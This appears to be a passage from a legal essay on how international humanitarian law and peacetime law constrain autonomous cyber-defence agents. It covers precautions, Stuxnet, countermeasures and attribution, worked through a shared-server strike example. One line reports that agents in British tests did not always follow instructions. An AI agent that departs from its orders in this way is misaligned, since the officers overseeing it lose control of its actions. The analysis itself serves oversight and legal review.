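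Support for binding rules grew quickly during the final year of the experts' work. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that favoured negotiating a binding instrument, 70 of them parties to the convention.

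In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and gives every member state a vote, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. Anews reported that the ICRC described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. That number shows strong support for negotiation but overstates support for a treaty, because an instrument need not be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 states backed binding rules at the convention's Review Conference the following month.

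The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

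Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The new mandate gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted that there was no immediate mandate to negotiate one. Austria had warned in September that another round of deliberation would not resolve the remaining disputes.

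The new mandate is still a modest advance, because the previous group had to produce only elements and this one is to produce an instrument. But any binding protocol would need the consent of states that opposed one in November. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where a few states could not block it, but it would not bind states that refused to join. Until states agree on something further, a force that uses the example agent in an armed conflict has to use existing IHL and its own government's policy to work out how much human control is necessary.

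## Precautions when a cyber operation is an attack in armed conflict

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out what a force must do before and during an attack, and is the most detailed protection for civilians in existing IHL. Most of its duties apply only if an operation is an "attack", and states disagree about when a cyber operation is one.

### When a cyber operation is an attack

Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, so a defensive strike on a hostile server can be an attack. Lawyers judge violence by its results, so a cyber operation counts as violent if its user should expect it to kill or injure people, or to damage or destroy objects, even indirectly. Schmitt (2022), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities*, gives the example of an operation against a power grid during a winter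 storm, which could kill people by cutting off their heating.

The word "attack" has two other uses that cause confusion. An "armed attack" is the UN Charter's condition for using force in self-defence, a separate question that Schmitt covered in *“Attack” as a Term of Art in International Law* (2012). US military doctrine also uses "cyberspace attack" for almost any action that noticeably degrades, disrupts or destroys something in cyberspace. Biller and Schmitt point out in *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations* (2019) that this is broader than the legal term, so an American order may use "attack" for an operation that the force's lawyers think is not an attack in the legal sense.

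The main dispute is whether an operation that stops a computer from working without physically damaging it is an attack. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found that 24 states had addressed the meaning of "attack" in their published positions. Twelve accept that an operation can be an attack without physical damage, six seem to require physical harm or something comparable, and six leave the question open.

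Even these numbers depend on how one reads some vague statements. New Zealand counts loss of function as an attack if it is "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent loss and place New Zealand in the stricter group, but *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a page kept by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), lists New Zealand among the states that accept loss of function.

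Israel takes the clearest strict position. It treats an operation that causes a loss of function as an attack only if physical damage causes the loss or is expected to follow from it. For example, cutting power to a military airfield would count if this was expected to make an aircraft crash. France counts any operation that stops equipment from providing its service, but a temporary loss counts only if the adversary has to act to restore the system, such as by replacing a part or reinstalling a network. The ICRC counts any operation designed to disable a computer or network.

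*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of legal experts, is the best-known guide to these questions. It sets out rules for cyber operations but does not bind states. The experts agreed that permanent loss of function counts as damage, but agreed on little beyond that.

Israel argues that the idea of an attack has always involved physical violence. Its reading also allows operations that many militaries want to conduct, such as blocking an enemy's civilian media with a flood of traffic. The objection is that this strict reading would leave serious disruption of civilian life outside the rules on attacks. Schmitt expects states to reject it as their own societies come to depend more on computers. That seems likely, though he notes that states with strong cyber forces may prefer to keep the law ambiguous.

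A cautious legal reviewer would allow the example agent to suspend the server abroad but not erase anything. Under the French test, the strike may not be an attack if the server comes back by itself after two hours, but it is one if the hosting company has to rebuild the machine. A milder strike can therefore fall outside the duties meant to limit its harm. The defenders can avoid this by applying Article 57 to any operation that would interrupt a civilian service. Schmitt proposes a similar policy, under which states would refrain from interfering significantly with essential civilian services, and from operations whose harm to civilians is excessive, even where they think the rules on attacks do not apply.

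### Whether data is an object

IHL protects civilian "objects", but it is unclear whether data counts as one. If it does, deleting a hospital's records could be an attack on a civilian object, and civilian records lost in a strike on a military target would count as civilian harm.

Only 11 states have addressed whether data is an object, according to Biggio and Kastelic. Seven say it is, two say it is not, and two are undecided. Most of the Tallinn experts accepted the traditional argument that an object must be visible and tangible, so data does not qualify. Mačák (2015) argues in *Military Objectives 2.0* that data should be included. It would be strange to protect a paper archive but not its electronic equivalent. But a broad rule could also forbid altering a civilian website to spread propaganda, which armies have long spread by other means.

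Some states take positions in between. Denmark does not generally regard data as an object, but it accepts in its statement on the UN's Cyber Policy Portal that destroying data can be an attack if injury, death or physical damage is foreseeable. France protects content, such as records, but when an operation changes the data that makes a system run, it looks at the effect on the equipment. Schmitt finds this approach appealing but doubts it has a basis in existing law.

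Biggio and Kastelic imagine malware that disrupts the power supply to two data centres, one running military simulations and the other storing social security records. They assume the malware will probably start fires, so everyone would call the operation an attack. But a planner who does not count data as an object would consider only the damage to the civilian building and its equipment, and could find the same fire much easier to justify than a planner who also counted the lost records.

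### What constant care still requires

Article 57 begins with the duty of constant care, which covers any activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. The duty therefore applies even to a program that is only exploring a network or copying itself towards a target.

One government, in a position available on the Cyber Policy Portal, counts an operation as an attack only if it causes physical damage, but still accepts that a force must consider the danger to civilians in every military operation and cannot blatantly disregard it. Biggio and Kastelic go further and hold that even operations short of attack may target only military objectives, with exceptions such as espionage and psychological operations.

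The matching rule in the Tallinn Manual is Rule 114. The Manual's experts agreed unanimously that "constant" rules out any period in which the people running an operation may ignore its effects on civilians. They thought this required awareness of the situation throughout the operation, not only during preparation. That awareness is hard to maintain with an agent that reports back as little as possible, like those the US Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE. The force would have to compensate by limiting what the agent may do to the machines it passes through.

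A force that corrupts the data used to train an enemy's targeting software may not directly damage anything, but if the software then starts to strike civilians at random, the force has not taken constant care. The duty of constant care is much vaguer than the rest of Article 57. It does not expressly require a force to verify a target or warn anyone, so the dispute over the word "attack" still matters.

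### The duties in Article 57

The duties to verify the target, limit the harm and refrain from an excessive attack fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and several others worried that this wording would put too much responsibility on junior officers. Most delegations kept it because a junior officer in close combat may have to make the decision. Jensen lists people who may be involved in a cyber attack, including those who build the tool, map the network, install the code and run it. An operator who has only an address and an order can verify very little, and the Tallinn experts would require only what is feasible in that position. But anyone who learns that the target may be protected must take appropriate steps.

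The table suggests one way to divide the work between people and software. Neither the Protocol nor the Manual prescribes a division.

| Duty | What a person settles beforehand | What the software can check while running | What changes as autonomy rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant care: Art. 57(1), Rule 114 | Which civilian networks the system may pass through, and what it may do there | Slowdowns or errors on the machines it uses | People set limits for whole networks instead of approving a route |
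| Verify the target: Art. 57(2)(a)(i), Rule 115 | What makes the target military, and how long that evidence stays good | Whether the machine still fits its description | People approve a description, so one mistake can affect every match |
| Limit harm through means and methods: Art. 57(2)(a)(ii), Rule 116 | Which effects are allowed, with the mildest first | Whether a milder effect has worked | The software picks the effect, so people must assess every option |
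| Refrain if harm would be excessive: Art. 57(2)(a)(iii), Rule 117 | The harm to expect, and the most that the advantage would justify | Whether more people use the target than the plan assumed | The estimate is older and has to cover more situations |
| Cancel or suspend: Art. 57(2)(b), Rule 119 | Which changes must stop the attack | Whether those changes have happened, and whether stop orders still arrive | More time passes between the decision and the effect |
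| Warn: Art. 57(2)(c), Rule 120 | Whether a warning would defeat the purpose, and what it should say | Whether the notice went out first | Nobody may know the time or target, so only a general warning is possible |
| Choose the least harmful target: Art. 57(3), Rule 118 | Which targets offer a similar advantage | Which of them seems to have the fewest civilian users | The software makes the comparison, so reviewers must test it |

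Machines shared by military and civilian users complicate verification in cyberspace. Under the prevailing view, any military use turns an object into a military objective, except for parts that are easy to separate. A server can therefore be a lawful target even if most of its users are civilians. But an attacker must not treat a data centre as a single target if it can feasibly distinguish the military servers inside from the civilian ones. Schmitt expects attackers to have fewer excuses for treating several systems as one as their tools become more precise.

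The duty to limit harm may require a force to use a cyber operation instead of a bomb. A force that can disrupt an air-defence system electronically, for example, may not have to hit the radars and missile sites. Schmitt thinks such an option is compulsory if it is available, reduces the risk to civilians and sacrifices no military advantage. The last condition may not be met, because using a cyber capability may reveal the flaw it exploits and allow the enemy to fix it. A commander may therefore reasonably save the capability for a more important target.

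Proportionality is the hardest duty to hand to software. Jensen quotes a computer scientist, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who points out that a system would have to learn from precise labels, but the rule is deliberately vague. Software can still enforce a limit set by a person. If an officer expected ten organisations to be using a server and the agent finds forty, the agent can stop without deciding whether the harm would be excessive.

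Lawyers also disagree about which harms count in the proportionality calculation. The rule lists death, injury and damage, so it may not cover disruption, the most common effect of cyber operations. Schmitt expects the rule to broaden, but more slowly than the meaning of "attack", because counting more kinds of harm would prohibit attacks on some valuable military targets.

He thinks the duty to cancel or suspend will "generally be meaningless" in cyber operations, because the effect follows launch almost instantly. This is true of a single command that disables a server, but much less true of software that waits for weeks, spreads between machines or strikes repeatedly. Jensen says that autonomous systems must be able to cancel an attack in response to new information, whether from outside or from the system itself. The duty to cancel probably becomes more important as autonomy rises, because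 more can change after the last human decision.

The duty to warn covers more than the harm that counts for proportionality, since it applies to any attack that "may affect the civilian population". If a force warned people to disconnect from a shared network before a strike, the enemy would hear the warning too, and could fix the flaw the attack relies on or take the system offline. The Protocol excuses a force from warning if circumstances do not permit it. In many cyber operations, the only practical warning may be a general one that shared systems could be attacked.

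### What speed excuses

The precautions must be "feasible", meaning practically possible in the circumstances, considering both military and humanitarian needs. Schmitt predicts that fast exchanges will leave too little time for careful target analysis and that armies will come to regard human involvement in some of them as infeasible. He may be right about what armies will do, but whether a check is feasible also depends on when someone could have made it.

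Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that speed should change the timing of precautions. He puts them in four groups. Reconnaissance means mapping an adversary's networks before any incident, and he considers this required where feasible. Coordination means relying on more than one algorithm, machine or sensor, often with one system watching another. Repairs reduce the damage after a response, and review means checking regularly how the software performs in the field.

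Suppose defenders have five minutes to answer an attack, but an analyst needs 20 minutes to find out who else uses a server, too long to finish during the attack. If enemy forces have used 60 servers in the past month, one analyst could have checked them all in advance in 20 hours. During the attack, the analyst would then only need to see whether anything had changed. A force that had not done this work beforehand could hardly cite the speed of the attack as its reason for not checking.

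Some attacks will come through a server that nobody has examined. When there is no time to find out who uses the server, the agent should block the traffic, a milder response than disabling the machine.

The weakest part of Margulies' scheme is its treatment of repair, which lets a planned software patch reduce the harm that counts against an attack. This seems fair only if the patch is ready and the victims are likely to use it, but a clinic might well refuse to install software from the army that had just shut down its server.

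### Limits built into the software

Operational constraints turn some of these precautions into limits on the software or its orders. Each prevents a particular failure and leaves others:

| Constraint | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Target list | The software attacks something that nobody approved | The list is out of date |
| Environment check | The software strikes after a different machine has taken over the address | A civilian machine has the same configuration |
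| Expiry date | Forgotten software strikes after the military reason has gone | The software does harm before that date |
| Limit on spreading | The software reaches networks that nobody assessed | Civilians depend on the target itself |
| Limit on learning | The software drifts away from the behaviour that reviewers tested | The tested behaviour was already wrong |
| Abort when in doubt | The software acts on weak evidence | The software is confident and mistaken |

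A force therefore needs several constraints at once. It should enforce them outside the AI model where it can, for example by withholding credentials, because agents in the British tests did not always follow instructions.

Constraints can also make a weapon useless, because an enemy that knows the agent aborts in doubtful cases may try to create doubt, perhaps by making a military server look like a school's. The force using the agent may have to accept some failed attacks or send doubtful cases to an officer.

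### How Stuxnet would fare

Stuxnet is the best public example of these constraints. It identified its targets by checking for Step 7, the Siemens program used to control the centrifuges at the Iranian plant. Its makers also gave it a self-destruct mechanism and an expiry date of 24 June 2012.

The constraints limited damage better than they limited spread. The worm copied itself to computers outside the plant, and when it was discovered in 2010, its expiry date was still about two years away. An expiry date limits how long software can act but doesn't confine it to one place. The target check also had to be precise, because other factories use Step 7 and a search for that program alone could not have distinguished an enrichment plant from a bottling plant.

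Some scholars think that Stuxnet would probably have satisfied distinction and proportionality, and that its constraints were what the duty of precautions requires. Schmitt uses it as an example of an operation against a specific target that spills over into civilian systems. These judgements are compatible, because an attack can affect civilian computers without causing excessive harm.

Stuxnet was not part of an existing armed conflict, and experts disagree on whether the damage it caused was enough to start one, so it is disputed whether IHL applied. If it did, someone would also have had to establish that the plant was a military objective.

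The dispute about attacks also applies to the infected civilian computers. If they kept working, their infection would count for little under the strict view, and perhaps under the French view too. France might count the loss if owners had to take the computers out of service and reinstall their software.

The case for Stuxnet seems fairly strong on proportionality but less certain on precautions. Article 57 requires a force to minimise civilian harm even when the harm would not be excessive. Three ICRC lawyers whom Schmitt cites have noted that designers can leave out self-propagation altogether. But Stuxnet had to get into a closed plant, and a version that spread less might never have reached it. Whether its makers could have limited the spread further depends on what they knew about the plant and its suppliers, which outsiders can only guess.

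### The strike on the shared server

Now suppose that the defender is at war with state A, whose forces are flooding the logistics network with traffic through the server in state B. A supply convoy needs the network for the next two hours. The clinic takes 300 bookings in a ten-hour day, or 30 an hour. (State B's rights are a separate question.)

The officer treats the proposed suspension as an attack. This avoids the argument over whether loss of function counts as an attack, and it adds little work because an analyst will spend 20 minutes on the server anyway.

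The traffic could be misleading, so the analyst looks for other evidence. Intelligence reports show that an enemy unit rents space on the server. On the prevailing view, this makes the server a military objective unless the rented space is easy to separate from the rest. The analyst also finds the clinic.

The officer considers the mildest measures first. Blocking the traffic at the network's boundary fails because the flood fills the line before reaching the boundary. If the agent could shut down only the space the enemy rents, the officer would have to choose that option, since it would give the same advantage without affecting the clinic. Suppose the hosting company's controls do not allow this. If the flood also depended on a second server with no civilian users, Article 57(3) would require the officer to choose that server instead. No such server exists here, so the remaining option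 is to suspend the shared machine for two hours.

The clinic would lose about 60 bookings, which the officer has to weigh against the value of getting the convoy away on time. The purpose of the bookings matters more than their number. A delay to routine check-ups is unlikely to be excessive, but if patients use the system to arrange dialysis, the officer should expect injuries. The suspension would then be an attack even on the strict view.

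If the officer approves, the agent can suspend the server for ten minutes at a time and wait for a fresh signal before each renewal. If the link between the officer and the agent then failed after half an hour, the clinic would lose at most five more bookings, compared with 45 under a single two-hour suspension. The officer can also stop renewing if the convoy leaves early or the clinic reports an emergency.

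A specific warning would give the enemy time to move to another server. The defenders could instead have announced at the start of the war that servers used for attacks might lose service. They can also notify the hosting company as soon as the suspension begins. That notice comes too late to count as an advance warning, but it lets the clinic take bookings by telephone.

### The defender's own networks

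Article 58 of the Protocol requires each party, as far as feasible, to move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives, to avoid placing military objectives in densely populated areas, and to take other necessary precautions against the dangers of military operations. Rule 121 of the Tallinn Manual applies these duties to cyber attacks.

For networks, the main precaution is to separate military systems from civilian ones. Malware aimed at a closed military network is less likely to spread to a hospital or bank. But complete separation is unrealistic because armed forces rely on commercial computers, satellites and cables. Undersea cables carry more than 95 percent of international data, and under the prevailing view, even a little military traffic can make a cable a lawful target. In 1923 an arbitration panel accepted that the United States had been entitled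 to cut a British-owned cable that carried Spanish military messages.

Suppose 200 of the logistics network's 5,000 machines also handle orders for civilian hospitals. The defenders could move those machines to a separate network, which would protect the hospitals if the enemy attacked the rest and reduce the harm if the defenders' own agent wrongly isolated military machines. If the defenders cannot separate the machines, they can keep backups and help the hospitals prepare to work without the network.

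State A endangered a clinic by choosing to share a server with it, but Article 58 may not cover this because the clinic is in state B and not under A's control. Even if A had broken the law, the defenders would still have to take every precaution in Article 57 to protect the clinic's patients.

The ICRC is leading work on a digital emblem that would mark protected computers and data much as a red cross marks a hospital. Software can read the prototype emblem and verify its claim of protection cryptographically. The example agent could look for an emblem before proposing a strike, but a missing emblem would not show that a server was military. An emblem on the clinic's booking system also would not protect the space that the enemy rents on the same machine.

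## Automated responses outside armed conflict

Most hostile cyber operations by states happen outside armed conflict, where Article 57 does not apply. A state that disables a foreign computer in peacetime must justify it under general international law. That law allows some responses, but its conditions assume that a government has days or weeks to decide, and an automated defensive system would have to meet them in seconds.

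Several governments want more freedom to strike back at cyber attackers. Japan approved rules that let its armed forces and police disable attackers' infrastructure from 1 October 2026, and Germany's interior minister has promised to destroy such infrastructure even abroad, according to LeMagIT's *Les doctrines de cyberdéfense face à un tournant ?*. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* reports that in August 2026 the US president set up a programme that lets vetted companies disrupt or destroy foreign information systems. The programme targets foreign criminal organisations, according to *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026). These plans do not necessarily involve automated responses, but any automated response under them would face the same legal conditions.

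### What a strike abroad can breach

International law ranks hostile acts by seriousness. A violation of sovereignty is the least serious, followed by unlawful intervention, the use of force and finally an armed attack, which entitles the victim to use force in self-defence. The National's *When does a cyber attack count as an act of war?* (2026) traces this order to a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, on American support for rebels in Nicaragua.

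In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, Schmitt (2020) argues that sovereignty is the rule cyber operations are most likely to break. A state can break it by causing certain effects on another state's territory, whether the computers there are public or private. It can also break it by interfering with work that only governments may do, such as running elections, or by doing that work itself on foreign soil. This second kind of breach requires no damage. For example, a police tool that automatically broke into a criminal's computer abroad would usurp the other state's law enforcement.

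Physical damage on foreign territory is clearly enough for a breach of sovereignty, and under the prevailing view so is permanent loss of function. States have not agreed on whether milder effects qualify. France claims that any effect produced on its territory by another state's digital means violates its sovereignty. If other states adopted that standard, suspending a foreign server for even ten minutes would be unlawful without a special justification.

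The United Kingdom denies that international law contains a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. In 2018 its attorney general accepted sovereignty as a principle but said he could not derive from it a specific ban on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. By 2020 France, the Netherlands, Austria, the Czech Republic and Switzerland had taken the opposite view, as had NATO in its cyber doctrine, although Britain entered a reservation to the doctrine. The Pentagon's general counsel expressed some sympathy for the British position. Schmitt thinks the rule is well founded in treaties and state practice, and suspects that some states avoid the broad French version because it would restrict their own operations. A UN working group ended five years of talks in July 2025 with a report that, as The National notes, reaffirmed existing rules and added none.

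Under the British view, briefly disrupting a foreign computer breaks no rule, so a state that wants to automate its defence needs no special justification for striking back this way. But it also has no legal complaint when someone briefly disrupts its own network.

States agree that the ban on intervention applies in cyberspace. An operation violates it by coercing another state on a matter that state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Altering vote counts is coercive, whereas spreading false stories before an election may only influence voters. Ransomware in a country's only international port is a crime if its purpose is to make money, but it becomes intervention if a state uses it to force a change in trade policy. An automated strike on the source of an attack will seldom count as intervention, because a state may not freely decide to attack other states'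 networks.

### When nobody intended the effect

A state can breach another state's sovereignty by accident. In one of Schmitt's examples, a state sends autonomous software to map a foreign system, and the software unexpectedly damages the system. The mapping is generally lawful as espionage, but the damage is a breach even though the state wanted only information. Intervention, by contrast, requires an intention to coerce. If spies stole vaccine research and the laboratories then had to shut down to check their data, the delay to the vaccine would not make the theft an intervention.

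It is less clear whether an honest and reasonable mistake excuses a state that strikes the wrong target. The Tallinn Manual accepts this excuse in self-defence, since a state that fails to answer an armed attack may suffer terribly. Most of its experts rejected the excuse for countermeasures, but a minority thought that states must also be able to defend themselves against lesser attacks without being punished for reasonable errors.

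Schmitt agrees with the majority that a mistake does not excuse a countermeasure against an innocent state, because that state would otherwise bear the damage and have no right to reparation. He adds that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more sensible it is for that state to bear the risk. This seems especially right for automated responses, because the defender chose to give up the time in which a person might have noticed the mistake.

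### Three grounds for striking back

A countermeasure is a response to another state's unlawful act. The conditions for countermeasures come mainly from the Articles on State Responsibility, a restatement of customary law that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A countermeasure's purpose must be to stop the unlawful act or obtain reparation, not to punish. It need not target the computer that launched the attack or be a cyber operation. It must be temporary, proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and it may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

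The injured state must also announce its countermeasure, offer to negotiate and call on the other state to stop. It may skip the announcement if the matter is urgent. France, the Netherlands and the United States hold that no notice is required where it would let the target prepare, and Britain holds the same where notice would reveal sensitive capabilities. According to Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, the urgency exception does not cover the call to stop. Some scholars doubt that this call is compulsory. On Stroppa's reading, an agent could not lawfully launch a countermeasure seconds after the first hostile traffic arrived. A government could instead make its demand after the first wave and authorise the agent to answer later ones.

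A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. A cyber operation that kills people or destroys a lot of property would qualify. States disagree about whether purely economic damage is enough, and the United States sets a lower threshold than most, treating any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. Stroppa knew of no state or international organisation that had publicly classed a cyber operation as an armed attack when she wrote. The National puts Stuxnet and the 2015 attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply in that category, but this is a commentator's view.

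Force must also be the last resort, and the state may use no more than it needs to end the attack. Margulies accepts that a state under an all-out attack on its power grid may have no time to find out whether its firewalls are holding. He would let the state test its defences beforehand and program the agent to rely on the results. That works for attacks resembling those in the tests, but a firewall that failed the tests might stop a new kind of attack, and the agent would then use force unnecessarily.

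Necessity is the only one of these grounds that clearly does not depend on a wrongful act or a known attacker. A state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It may not seriously harm another state's essential interests, and it cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation. Software would have to recognise an essential interest to act on this ground, even though necessity seems the easiest ground to automate because the attacker need not be identified. France also regards the decision to invoke necessity as a political one for a government to make case by case.

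| Condition | Countermeasure | Self-defence | Necessity | What software can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A state's unlawful act | An armed attack | Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | Effects on its own network, but not their legal category |
| Responsible party | A state | A state, or on a disputed view any attacker | Nobody in particular | Where the traffic came from, but not who is legally responsible |
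| Notice | Call to stop, then notice unless urgent | No prior notice | No prior notice | Whether an official has recorded the call |
| Other options | The measure must serve to end or repair the wrong | Nothing short of force would work | No other way exists | Whether a block has stopped the traffic |
| Scale | Proportionate to the injury | No more than ending the attack requires | No serious harm to others' essential interests | Machines affected and hours lost, but not how much they matter |
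| Duration | Temporary, and reversible as far as possible | Until the attack ends | While the peril lasts | Whether the attack has stopped and the reply has expired |

Software is most useful for enforcing limits that people have already set, especially limits on duration. A response that continues after the attack has ended starts to look like punishment, and a software agent can stop within seconds of the last hostile packet, faster than any officer could.

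### Attribution

Finding the source of an attack is partly a technical problem. Software can trace traffic to an address or identify a particular machine by its serial number. But countermeasures are lawful only against a state that is responsible for the attack, for example because the attackers belonged to its armed forces or acted on its instructions or under its control. The evidence for that may be an intercepted conversation or a payment, neither of which appears in the traffic.

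Suppose the defenders are 99 percent sure that an attack came through a certain server. They are 90 percent sure that a particular group was using the server, and if it was, 80 percent sure that the group was acting for state A. The chance that A is responsible through this chain is then:

0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.71

An agent that reported only its confidence in the technical result would report 99 percent. If the defenders struck 40 times on evidence like this, they should expect to blame A wrongly about 11 or 12 times.

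Attackers can also plant false evidence, and an agent may be biased in ways that help them. Margulies warns that software trained on lists of likely culprits might routinely attribute attacks to a state such as Iran. The attribution would often be right, but another attacker who knew about the bias could exploit it.

States disagree on how much proof they must provide. France, Britain and the United States say they have no duty to publish their evidence, while the Netherlands says a state that uses force in self-defence carries a heavy burden of proof. Even a government with time to investigate may prefer not to name the attacker. In August 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it had stopped a campaign against its aviation, energy and education sectors, but did not say who was behind it. In The National's view, the omission was deliberate, because accusing a state raises many legal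 questions.

Stroppa, whose sources run to 2023, argues that programmers cannot encode the human judgment that attribution needs. This now looks too strong, since a language model can read intelligence reports and argue for a conclusion. Showing that its conclusions are reliable is much harder. Testers can check whether an agent picks the right server in hundreds of prepared cases, but few real attributions have a confirmed answer to test against.

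A state cannot take countermeasures against criminals working for themselves. If another state fails in its duty to stop them, that state may itself be acting unlawfully, and the victim could then take countermeasures against it. Otherwise the victim has to rely on necessity or, if the harm is grave enough, on the disputed right of self-defence against private groups. These limits are a difficulty for the American programme against criminal organisations. Using companies would not avoid them, because a government is legally responsible for what a company does on its instructions.

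### Margulies's bargain

Margulies wants victims to be able to respond quickly but carefully. He proposes giving a state some latitude on proportionality, which he calls a "margin of appreciation", if it takes the same four kinds of precaution he sets out for wartime. Its response could then be lawful even if it were somewhat larger than the original injury.

Margulies bases the victim state's latitude on a 1978 arbitration between France and the United States. France had refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on a route from San Francisco to Paris, and the United States threatened to stop all Air France flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The tribunal ruled that this was not clearly disproportionate, even though it affected far more flights, and said that proportionality can at best be judged "by approximation". Margulies concludes that the victim deserves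 some deference. If the law demanded an exact match, a careful state would have to choose a weaker response to be safe, and that response might not change anything. The latitude still has limits. Disrupting French financial networks over a dispute about planes would have attacked a much more important interest.

The precautions work as follows:

- Reconnaissance. An agent cannot aim accurately at networks that nobody has mapped, so Margulies would make espionage compulsory where it is feasible. If the only way in is for an agent to carry a memory stick into a foreign building, the state has to send one.
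- Coordination. The state uses several detection methods that check one another. An adversary may alter its code so that a government network looks civilian to one program, but it is harder to fool two that work differently. Margulies compares this with the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which software relied on a single faulty sensor.
- Repair. If the reply damages other systems, the state provides a software patch where it can, perhaps through a neutral organisation if the countries do not trust each other.
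- Review. After a mistake, investigators outside the chain of command, with help from civilian engineers, vary the agent's inputs to find out what caused the error. The designers then have to act on the findings.

Margulies thinks existing law already lets a state cite its precautions as evidence that it took care and that its reply was proportionate. He also proposes a separate duty to take precautions outside armed conflict, and a rule that a state must take them to earn latitude. He sees signs that the law is moving this way. For instance, the Pentagon's law of war manual says that cyber operations should not unnecessarily inconvenience civilians or neutral persons, though critics read this as American policy rather than law. He calls repair the least practicable of the four precautions and the furthest from current law, and suggests that the other three might be enough.

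### Whether preparation should earn latitude

Compulsory reconnaissance may itself be an intrusion. The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether a spy who inserts a memory stick on foreign soil violates sovereignty. Margulies would declare this lawful, arguing that better knowledge makes everyone's responses more accurate. But even remote mapping breaches sovereignty if it accidentally causes enough damage, so a state could break the law through a precaution meant to ensure compliance.

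In Margulies's main example, a state hides software in another government's networks that watches for signs of an attack and can strike back from inside. Margulies defends espionage that only copies data, but this software can also do damage. A government that discovers it cannot easily tell whether it is a precaution or the first stage of an attack, and may respond as if an attack had begun.

Coordination between systems helps only if they make different errors. Two detectors trained on the same threat reports may well attribute an attack to the same wrong state, and the officer would see two matching results.

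There is a reasonable case for giving states some latitude to respond, because without it a state that attacks first gains an advantage that the victim may never lawfully recover. *The Illusion of Sovereignty* (Andreichyn and Demediuk, 2026), drawing on the experience of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, argues that aggressors deliberately stay below the level of an armed attack, where ambiguous law can keep the victim from acting.

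Latitude on the scale of a reply could also encourage haste, because a state would face lighter consequences for an excessive one. Margulies would answer that a state gets this latitude only if it takes precautions. However, those precautions come either before the incident (reconnaissance and coordination) or after the reply (repair and review), so a well-prepared state could still reply too quickly. Latitude on scale also does not help with attribution, since a proportionate reply against the wrong state is still unlawful. It would be safer to let precautions excuse an accidental excess but not a planned one. Margulies goes further and would allow a modest excess over the original injury.

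### The strike on the server in peacetime

Suppose the defender is at peace and has set its agent to disable the source of any flood of hostile traffic without waiting for an officer's approval. State A's intelligence service rents space on a server in state B and uses it to flood the defender's logistics network. Supplies are late, but nobody is hurt.

The agent correctly traces the traffic to an address in B but wrongly treats B as the attacker, although B's government knows nothing about the flood. The agent suspends the server for two hours, and the clinic loses about 60 bookings. If the suspension is serious enough to breach B's sovereignty, as it would be on the French view, the defender needs a lawful ground for it.

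The defender cannot claim self-defence, because delayed supplies are not an armed attack. It also cannot justify the strike as a countermeasure, because B has done nothing unlawful, and on the majority view the defender's honest mistake does not excuse the strike. The defender would owe B reparation, and B could take countermeasures of its own.

Correctly attributing the flood to A would not solve the problem, because the server is in B. If the flood unlawfully interferes with the defender's government functions, the defender may take countermeasures against A, but these excuse only breaches of A's rights. Necessity could excuse a breach of B's rights, but late supplies in peacetime are hardly a grave peril, and the defender has other ways to deal with the flood.

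The clinic's losses would count against the strike in any case. A suspended server can be restored, but a patient who missed an appointment may have lost the chance of early treatment. Margulies would count such losses even if the attacker had repaired the software promptly. His precautions would also help, because defenders who had mapped the server beforehand would have known about the clinic, and a second system that checked who rented the space might have cast doubt on whether B was responsible.

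The defender should ask B to disconnect the server or consent to the strike, since a strike with B's consent would not be a breach. B's officials can probably identify the customer faster than the defender can. If they know about the flood and refuse to act, B may be breaching its duty to prevent harm from its territory, and the case for a countermeasure against B becomes much stronger.

Meanwhile, the agent can isolate affected machines and block the traffic. Both actions take place within the defender's own network, so they do not breach B's sovereignty, and the defender can take them without knowing who is attacking. The Tallinn Manual treats blocking another state's traffic as retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act that a state may take without proving a prior wrong. If the flood fills the defender's internet connection before it reaches the network boundary, the defender can ask its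 internet provider to filter the traffic upstream.

Stroppa considers retorsion the only kind of reply that states can leave to software, and then only with caution. She also suggests that an agent could open a way into the adversary's network and let people decide whether to use it. That seems riskier than blocking the adversary, because the agent might damage the system on the way in or enter the network of an innocent state.

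### Two automated defenders

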